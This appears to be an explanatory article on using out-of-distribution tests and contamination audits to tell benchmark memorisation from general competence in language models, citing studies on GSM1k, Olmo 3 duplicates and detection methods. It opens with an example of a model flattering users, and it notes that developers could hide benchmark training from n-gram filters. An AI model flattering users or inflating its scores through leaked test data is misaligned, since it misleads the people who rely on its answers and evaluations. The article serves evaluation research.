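# Using out-of-distribution tests to separate training-data effects from general competence in AI models

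## What the test is meant to separate

An out-of-distribution test measures an AI model on inputs that differ, in some specified respect, from its training data. Researchers use such tests to work out why a model behaves as it does. A model may score well on an exam because its training data contained the questions, or because it has an ability that works on any question of that kind. Bad behaviour can also be specific to the training data or general. A model that flatters users who ask about their poems may have learned this from training conversations about poems, or it may flatter users whatever they ask about. Researchers usually distinguish these explanations by changing the inputs so that they no longer resemble the training data, then checking whether the high score or the flattery persists.

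### Models, benchmarks and scores

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are values set by training. A program gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the examples are mostly passages of text, many from the web, and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. Later training, on questions paired with good answers and on tasks that reward success, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The resulting parameters capture broad regularities, such as grammar or the steps of long division, and can also store particular passages almost word for word.

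A benchmark is a standardised test for models. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat each one as a task and a scoring rule that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Nobody observes the reasoning itself. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that people present benchmark results as measurements, but a claim about capability is an inference from the score and already rests on some theory of what being capable at the task means.

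For decades, researchers split their data in two, trained a model on one part and scored it on the other, so that memorizing the training examples would not raise its score. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* explains that this precaution has weakened because models now train on huge crawls of the web, whose contents the evaluator neither knows nor controls. A weaker model may therefore outscore a stronger one because it trained on more material relevant to the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same further training on the task before comparing them. This makes the ranking fairer, but it does not show how much of any one model's original score came from training on relevant material.

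### In and out of distribution

A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. The training distribution of a typical web-trained model includes a great deal of English news and very little Faroese poetry. A test is in-distribution when its inputs follow the same pattern as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, put this formally. Write x for an input and y for the right answer. The probability of meeting the two together splits into two factors:

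p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how common the input is, and p(y | x) determines which answer goes with it, so it effectively defines the task. Statisticians call a change in p(x) but not p(y | x) a covariate shift, in which the inputs are unfamiliar but the task is the same. A test of competence needs this kind of shift, because a failure is hard to interpret if the right answers change too. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but may well be praise in a mascara review. A tester can often fix the problem by stating the new circumstances in the question, which makes them part of the input. For example, a test can fairly ask for addition in base 9 if the question specifies the base.

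An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set and in a particular respect. *TinyStories* is a collection of simple stories, generated by the language model GPT-4, with almost no spelling mistakes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch on these stories and puts typos into a chosen share of the words. Misspelt text is OOD for that model but ordinary for a model trained on the web. The researchers chose this toy setting because true OOD data is hard to define for models with such vast training sets.

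Test items can also be more or less distant from the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar set holds positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves for each side and kept only positions absent from the database. For the out-of-distribution set, they placed both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares, creating valid positions that would almost never arise in human play. The same rules of chess apply to all three sets. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all played worse as the positions became less familiar.

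### Why "training data or model?" is the wrong question

Everything a model has learned came from training, so a good answer can't be credited to the model rather than its training data. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, describes generalisation as the use of patterns from training data to produce new outputs. Memorisation and generalisation also have no sharp line between them. *Memory Dial* (2026) cites survey work that places memorisation on a spectrum, from exact recall to reuse of the data's general statistical make-up. Models can even generalise from what they have memorised. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), eight models learned facts by rote and then generalised from them after a little further training.

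The test is meant to show how far a behaviour extends beyond the examples that produced it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a giant lookup table of memorised sums with a general procedure for addition. Both could come from the same training data and would get every sum in the table right, but only the procedure works on a new sum. A training-data artefact, such as the lookup table, is behaviour that holds only near particular training examples, or under the conditions usual in them, and fails when those change. General competence is an ability that keeps working when the features tied to particular training examples change but the task stays equally hard. It need not resemble the way humans do the task, and Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's procedure merely because a person would use a different one.

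Whether the distinction matters in practice depends on what the model is expected to do. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) address the objection that developers could simply add every common task to the training data. They accept this as a legitimate aim but ask developers to be explicit about it, and they doubt that filling in between known examples is always as good as handling new ones. A model trained on common tasks may be good enough for someone whose work consists of them, but its success on those tasks is not enough to support a claim about problems nobody has met yet.

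### Five rivals to general competence

A high score can also have five explanations narrower than general competence. The narrowest is that the model recalls the test item. For example, a web page in the training data might contain a GSM8K problem and its solution, and the model outputs the number from that page. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or equivalent material, in the training data.

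A model may also have learned from a semantic duplicate, a training item that is worded differently from the test item but teaches the model enough to solve it. Spiesberger and colleagues, who use this definition, give an example from a programming benchmark. One problem requires a function to flatten a nested list, and they found a differently written function for the same job in the training data of the open model Olmo 3.

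A model can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark. Hupkes and colleagues describe tests in which a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation was so common in the contradicting sentences that a model could often get the answer without reading the other sentence. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On a control benchmark that tests the same ability, accuracy stayed at 28 to 30%. Olmo 3 was already near chance on the control before this training, so the flat score is only weak evidence that it learned nothing broader.

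Broader still is exposure to the domain. Hupkes and colleagues note that "domain" has no precise definition; it usually means a body of material with its own subject or style. Domain contamination is training on the kind or style of material that a test treats as new, even when no test item was in the data. An image model may recognise drawings of dogs, in a test designed for models that had trained only on photographs, because the web is full of drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, attribute a significant part of the performance of CLIP, a widely used image model, to exposure of this sort. (The vocabulary is not settled. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses "domain-level contamination" for training on one random part of a benchmark and testing on another, which is closer to learning the benchmark's habits.)

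The broadest alternative to general competence is a procedure that works only under the usual conditions. For example, a model may add any two numbers correctly in base 10 but make mistakes in base 9. This alternative is the hardest to distinguish from general competence because the model has a real procedure that works on new inputs, and leaked test questions aren't needed to explain its success.

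### The logic of a shifted test

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the best-known case. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems, and a commission judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answer, and also kept the horse from seeing the questioner's face. Hans failed, though the arithmetic was no harder, because he had been relying on questioners' faces to tell when to stop tapping.

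An OOD test has the same design. The tester names one rival explanation, works out which feature of the inputs it depends on, and makes a deliberate change, the shift, that removes this feature while keeping the task and its difficulty. Then the tester compares scores:

drop = original score − shifted score

If training-data effects account for the whole score, the score on the shifted test should fall to chance. If general competence accounts for it, the drop should be close to zero. Pleiss and colleagues use the ratio of the two scores instead of the difference, and say the ratio is meaningful only if the model beats chance on the familiar material. The same condition applies to the drop, because a score already at chance can't be expected to fall further.

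| Rival explanation | A shift that removes what it depends on |
|---|---|
| Recall of the test item | Reword the question and change its details |
| Semantic duplicates | Write a question that no training item's solution covers |
| Habits of one benchmark | Use a control benchmark built in a different way |
| Exposure to the domain | Use a subject or style absent from the training data |
| Procedures tied to usual conditions | Set a counterfactual task: the familiar task under changed rules, which needs the same procedure but has different answers |

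An out-of-distribution test rules out only the explanation for a model's success that its shift removes. Rewording a question prevents a model from answering by recalling the exact text, but the model could still pass because its training data included semantic duplicates, which are other rewordings of the same question.

### When a drop is informative

Three conditions have to hold before a drop counts as evidence for the rival explanation.

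The shifted inputs must differ from the training data in the named respect. Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for studies that take this for granted, often because the training data is not public. If the training data did contain similar material, the artefact persists despite the shift, and the measured drop in performance is too small. Testers without access to the data often rely on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data is supposed to end.

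The shifted test must be no harder than the original, or the drop in performance will overstate the effect of training data. Pleiss and colleagues give most weight to the finding that models proposed illegal moves far more often on the scattered boards, although the rules for legal moves are the same on every board. This is better evidence than weaker play would be, since an unfamiliar position may simply be harder to play well. But scattered pieces probably create more checks and pins than an ordinary opening does, which makes the same rules harder to apply. A reference model known not to have seen the original test can help estimate this effect, because its own drop shows how much harder the shifted test is.

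The shift must also not add an auxiliary demand, which is something the test requires besides the ability of interest. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. The more demanding formats gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over whether a test added such a demand. Language models did worse on letter puzzles when the testers scrambled the alphabet. One group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy, and another replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly.

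It is hard to identify the cause of a drop in score from its size alone. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 known questions correctly but only 70 of 100 rewritten ones, a drop of 20 percentage points. If the two sets are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 9 to 31 points, so luck is an unlikely cause, but at least three other causes could explain the result.

- The model can work out 70 of the original questions and has memorised the answers to 20 more. Rewriting makes those 20 answers useless. A reference model of equal ability would score about 70 on both sets.
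- None of the questions was in the training data, but whoever rewrote them put in longer divisions, and 20 problems that the model could do are now beyond it. The reference model would lose about 20 points as well.
- Nothing leaked and the arithmetic is as easy as before, but the rewritten questions require a fraction in lowest terms. The model finds 90 correct values and gives 20 of them as decimals, which the scoring program marks wrong. Accepting decimals would bring the score back to 90.

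Only the first cause is a training-data artefact, and a real drop may mix all three. The steps therefore follow an order, both for someone running the test and for someone judging it afterwards. The first step is to state the rival explanation and check what the model trained on. The next is to choose the shift, match difficulty and measure the drop. Researchers who control the training data can also remove the suspect material or make data for the purpose, then train again. Interpreting the result comes last.

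## Checking that a test lies outside the training data

Before changing any inputs, a tester should find out what the model was trained on. How much they can learn depends on their access. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so anyone can search it. Other developers release a model without its data, so a tester can see only the probability that the model gives to each word of a text. Many commercial models return only text. Searching the data gives the most direct evidence, but even a thorough search can miss material that teaches a model the answers.

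### Matching word sequences

The simplest search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input). The tester picks n, searches the training data for every n-gram in a test item, and counts the item as contaminated if any of them matches. If n is too small, the search matches stock phrases in unrelated documents, and if n is too large, it misses copies in which someone changed a few words.

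Spiesberger and colleagues collected the procedures that developers have disclosed. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. DeepSeek used 10-grams for its R1 model, and Anthropic used 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5, along with exact and partial string matches. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check on meaning, and it gives no details.

By this standard, a text can be absent from the training data while the information in it is present. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded which documents it continued with exactly the right next 25. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly completed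 about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact occurrence of the completed passages and trained new models on the remaining text. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word, depending on model size.

When the researchers looked up a random handful of these passages, every one had near-copies in the original data that differed just enough to escape the filter. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, brought the figure down to about 1%. The remaining completions were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular stretch. A tester can therefore go wrong in both directions. A clean n-gram search doesn't show that the information was missing, and a perfect completion doesn't prove that the exact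 text was there. (*Train Once, Answer All* repeats the set-up on another open model. Many of the memorised documents *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) lists are software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to circulate in many slightly different versions.)

Liu and colleagues also taught models a text without ever showing it to them intact. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. Then they fine-tuned existing models, training them a little further on this small set of copies. When they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could reproduce the original. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case, which changes how the text splits into tokens, also worked, but cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed.

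A dishonest developer could use such tricks to train on a benchmark and still pass an n-gram check. This can also happen by accident, because the web is full of excerpts, misquotations and sloppy transcriptions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "mosaic memory", in which models piece a passage together from partly overlapping versions of it.

### Searching by meaning

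A search by embedding can find a reworded copy of a test item even if the two have no long string in common. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The search also returns a lot of material that is only on the same topic, so a person or another language model has to judge whether the closest matches are copies.

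Spiesberger and colleagues ran this kind of search on Olmo 3. They took a random 1% of the text from its main training run and all of the data from its later instruction training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They searched this data for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), the murder mysteries in MuSR, and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). For MBPP and CodeForces, they took up to 100 matches per test item from each of five training datasets, all from the most similar 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each match was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model reviewed the pairs it marked as duplicates.

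The search found at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so a tester who checked only that match would have missed most of the contamination. The researchers found nothing similar to MuSR in the data they searched.

They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates, including 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But false alarms can inflate the count of items with at least one duplicate. The judge labeled about 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If such errors were independent, 100 unrelated matches would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The second review should have removed many of these. The MBPP result also has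 stronger support than the at-least-one count, because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of its problems.

The definition of a duplicate matters more. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching training item, it is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a student who spotted this unaided would deserve some credit. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the duplicates by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements but the same underlying algorithm. Rewordings in the same language made up only 10% and 19%. Much of what they call contamination is therefore close to a student having studied the method.

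Standard filters removed few of the confirmed duplicate pairs. The researchers applied several developers' procedures, and the best single one, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. No single procedure removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the procedures removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These percentages understate what filters achieve, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and removed the duplicates it caught. They do show that filtered data can still contain many duplicates.

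The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for correct answers. For puzzles on grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies. The score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no duplicates in that stage's data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. String matching misses much else, but it is good at catching exact copies, so a tester should still run it.

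### What duplicates do to a score

A duplicate in the training data may not have changed the score, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the items in one half, and tested it on the original items from both. For the semantic duplicates, they wrote new versions of the test items. For instance, each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts about two suspects, so they could generate a new story from the same tree or change facts that did not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the worked solutions for training.

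| Benchmark and training material | Half used for training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
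| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR both halves improved equally, so the model did not simply store answers. It may have learned a method, such as checking each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, that works on every mystery from the same generator but may not work on other detective puzzles. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts in the corpus left the MuSR score between 65% and 69%, so material on related topics was not enough. The quality of the worked solutions also affected accuracy, which reached only 81% to 83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

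Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score. The model had also trained on about half of this benchmark before the experiment, so many items in the "other half" were not new to it. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark used as the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The gain is a little over twice its standard error if the two scores are independent. The model seems to have learned something about programming that was useful beyond MBPP, as a tester would expect from general competence. Exact copies of MBPP items did not have this effect.

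Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls were weak. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the control for MuSR. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so a real improvement at logic puzzles might not show up there. Only MBPP had a control that was both close in subject and well within the model's ability, and the score on that control rose. The experiments are good evidence that duplicates raise scores on items the model has not seen, but much weaker evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark.

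Half a benchmark is also a lot of contamination. To test a more realistic amount, the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in ordinary training data. Of the MBPP matches in the most similar 0.1%, 40% were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They then took 10,000 ordinary examples, replaced 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and fine-tuned three models on the result for ten passes. They compared each model with one trained only on ordinary examples. On the mysteries without duplicates in training, the models trained on duplicates scored higher, with Olmo 3 at 62.4% against 51.0%, Qwen3 at 68.9% against 59.0%, and Qwen3.5 at 74.7% against 63.3%.

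The rate is realistic only in a limited sense, because it comes from easy Python exercises and the natural rate for MuSR appears to be close to zero. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, one training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap came from a fall in the comparison model's score. The two Qwen models showed a difference by the fifth pass, which makes the overall result more convincing.

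### When answers follow the frequency of the data

A model's answers may depend on how often the training data links certain words, even if no document resembles the test item. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this distributional memorization and define it as a correlation. They start from pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer. In translation, for example, a pair might be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. For each pair they estimate how strongly the training data links the two:

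P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

They also record the probability the model gives to the answer phrase when it is shown the question. They then use the Spearman correlation to compare the rank order of the two sets of probabilities. A value near 1 would mean that the model's probabilities rank the answers in nearly the same order as those from the training data.

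Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. It was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the correlation was clearer for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, and it shrank as the models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K. Translation improved with the number of matching phrase pairs in the data, but larger models also produced more pairs that never occurred in the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were transferring a translation skill rather than following the frequencies.

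The GSM8K result is weak evidence about mathematical competence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The measure is also only a correlation, and facts that people write about often may be easier for other reasons, such as appearing in more varied contexts. As a partial check, the researchers rewrote the task instructions to resemble the training data more closely or less closely. On TriviaQA, the largest Pythia model scored 28.7% with familiar wording and 23.2% with unfamiliar wording, while on GSM8K the difference was 0.1 points. Testers who use factual questions should therefore expect the frequency of a fact to matter even when the data contains no copy of the question.

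### Copies of long answers

Many newer benchmarks require a model to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how scores on such benchmarks change when the training data contains the test set. They trained small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, including between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in the training data. Scores stayed near zero with up to about 10 copies, but jumped to the highest level the models reached at around 100.

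These gains came from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, however many copies it had trained on. On MuSR, by contrast, the gain carried over to other items. Olmo 3 could already solve many of the MuSR mysteries and had worked solutions to learn from, whereas these models had almost no mathematical ability and could score only by memorising. How far a gain from contamination spreads probably depends on what the model could already do.

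Randomness in a model's output also easily disrupts its recall of a long answer. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about 2, and those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long solutions, because a single wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of the memorised text. A steep fall in scores at higher temperature is therefore a warning sign only of word-for-word memorisation.

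Training on more fresh text reduced the effect of the copies of the test. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate set of training problems helped models that had seen few copies but hurt those that had seen more than 10, apparently because those models forgot what they had memorised.

Even a single copy of the test in the training data affected the models' probabilities, though it did not raise their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on the test solutions, which is low when a model gives high probability to the actual text. With one copy in the data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the researchers estimated for a model trained without the test but with unlimited computing power. The comparison is rough because the estimate extrapolates from a few very small models. Still, the result explains why people who can't see the training data look for contamination in the probabilities.

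### Evidence from probabilities

The simplest detectors test one text at a time. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model on average, so an unusually low value suggests that the text was in the training data. Min-k% Prob uses only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that even the unusual words in a text from the training data will have fairly high probabilities. CDD samples many answers to the same prompt, with some randomness, and checks whether they are nearly identical, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities.

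Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD, perplexity and Min-k% Prob on small Pythia models fine-tuned on benchmark items. In 27 conditions with the largest model, CDD did clearly better than guessing in only 7, while perplexity did so in 26 and Min-k% Prob in 25. CDD failed whenever the model had learned from the items without memorising an answer word for word. When fine-tuning adjusted only about 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains, CDD did no better than guessing on GSM8K, even when each item appeared ten times in the training data, while perplexity was right 78% of the time. These figures overstate how well all three methods would work in a real audit, because Sela set the decision thresholds using the correct labels, which an auditor would not have.

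The probability-based methods also have limits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes Min-k% Prob as good at finding verbatim overlap but worse at finding paraphrases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which modern models gave similar probabilities to texts inside and outside their training data.

Because the evidence from any one text is weak, some methods pool it over a whole benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models, and knew the training data for most of them. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, and each method failed in a different way.

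- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has certainly not seen. It worked well when the two sets were truly alike. But it wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of MMLU and on DROP, a reading benchmark, probably because their training and test questions differ in style or difficulty.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison texts. A benchmark contains too little material to train a good generator, so the artificial texts were easy to tell from the real ones. With much more data, the number of correct verdicts in one set of tests rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.
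- CoDeC checks whether showing a model other items from the same dataset makes it less confident about an item. It could separate broad classes of data, but it gave similar scores to the part of a dataset that the model had trained on and the part it had not.

Zarzecki and colleagues also applied two of the methods to commercial models whose training data is not fully public. Unlike Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 showed no sign of training on GSM8K, and its CoDeC scores were lower. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train it on the GSM8K training set. Nobody outside Google can check this, and the methods had made many mistakes where their results could be checked.

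A detector that finds nothing may simply have had too few items to work with. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how much contamination an audit could have missed. Let m be the number of items, and let e be the detector's efficacy: the gap between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. An audit that raises a false alarm 5% of the time has an 80% chance of detecting contamination if the share of contaminated items is at least about

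2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

If e is 0.5, the smallest contamination the audit could detect is about 7% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set and 31% of MuSR's 250 murder mysteries. A result of "no evidence" on MuSR would therefore be compatible with a model having seen a quarter of the mysteries. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable for small numbers of items. It gave the wrong number of items to test in all nine set-ups that passed their validity checks. They recommend simulating the actual audit instead. In their experiments, paraphrases also left a weaker trace than exact copies, so an audit calibrated on exact copies will look more sensitive than it is.

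### What a tester can claim

When the training data is open, a tester can report what the search covered and what it found. A defensible claim might be that no test item shares 13 consecutive tokens with the training data, and that a judge with a known error rate found no duplicates among the 100 closest matches to each item. If only some items have duplicates, the tester can report the score on the rest separately. This would not have worked for MBPP, where every item had a duplicate. A search for duplicates also doesn't establish whether the model has trained on the general kind of material in the test. To address that problem, image researchers have built classifiers that sort training data by domain.

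When a closed model's probabilities are available, testers can usually make only comparative claims, such as that one model shows stronger signs of exposure to a benchmark than others do. They need a set of truly similar unseen items to support a finding of contamination, and if they find none, they need to state how much contamination the audit could have detected. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data remains a more reliable basis for claims about contamination than any of the detectors.

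Without access to the training data or the model's probabilities, an auditor has very little evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, audited six models using only public interfaces. They found 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions on the web with their answers, so a developer could have collected them, but this doesn't show that one did. They also hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked the models to restore it. On average, this test flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, but it counted a question if a model restored just one missing word, which a competent reader can often guess from context.

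In another experiment, 100 questions were reworded. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, and by 7.0 when it referred to people and things indirectly. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written, so the rewording did more than remove familiar text. Rather than reword existing questions, a tester does better to choose ones that could not have been in the training data, such as newly written questions, like those in GSM1k, a fresh counterpart to GSM8K, or questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

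## Writing new questions of the same kind

The smallest shift a tester can make is to write new questions with the same task, style and difficulty as the old ones. A model can't answer these by recalling the old answers, but the test can't detect shallow generalisation because the new questions share the benchmark's patterns.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

The best-known test of this kind comes from Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to match GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems, then wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and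 the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. The researchers then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

Three checks tested whether the new problems (GSM1k) matched the old ones (GSM8K). In the first, 19 people who had not written any of the problems looked at sets of five, each with one new problem among four old ones, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it gives no sign that GSM1k is harder. The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data is older than GSM8K. They scored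 about the same on both sets, though both are so weak at word problems that their scores had little room to drop.

Zhang and colleagues tested models between April and July 2024 and found drops of up to 8%. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse, which suggests their developers had tuned them to the benchmark. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed almost no drop, and some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k.

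### Two explanations for a small drop

The developers of the strongest models may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that a leak no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data more carefully for its largest model alone. Nobody outside Mistral can check this, and one company's models can differ in their training data for other reasons. But memorising can add little to a strong model's score, which fits their explanation. A model that can already solve 95% of the problems would gain only 5 points from memorising every answer.

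A drop also doesn't mean that a model lacks the ability. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 could not have memorised those answers, so its skill is real, though its GSM8K score exaggerated it.

To test whether leaked questions had caused the drops, the researchers measured the average per-character probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The strength of the link is uncertain because the paper's abstract reports a Spearman r² of 0.36, while a later section gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make r² only about 0.13. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, was 0.29, which fits the weaker correlation better.

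Some models didn't follow the pattern. The Llemma models gave the test a high probability, but their scores barely dropped, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. One version of Mistral 7B, trained with rewards for correct reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops although it gave the test a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward training may have leaked correct chains of reasoning but not the questions. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. A drop on new questions can therefore show that a score depended on the old benchmark even if no test item leaked.

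### Questions from templates

Writing over a thousand problems by hand takes a lot of work, and the problems are no longer new once they appear in training data. An easier method is to turn an existing question into a template and have a program fill in new details. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava et al., 2024) did this for 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. One problem asks for the probability that the two E's in "SIXTEEN" are not side by side after its letters are shuffled. The answer is 5/7, and for any word of n letters with exactly two E's it is (n − 2)/n. The researchers wrote one function to produce a random word, another to put it into the question and a third to compute the answer. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

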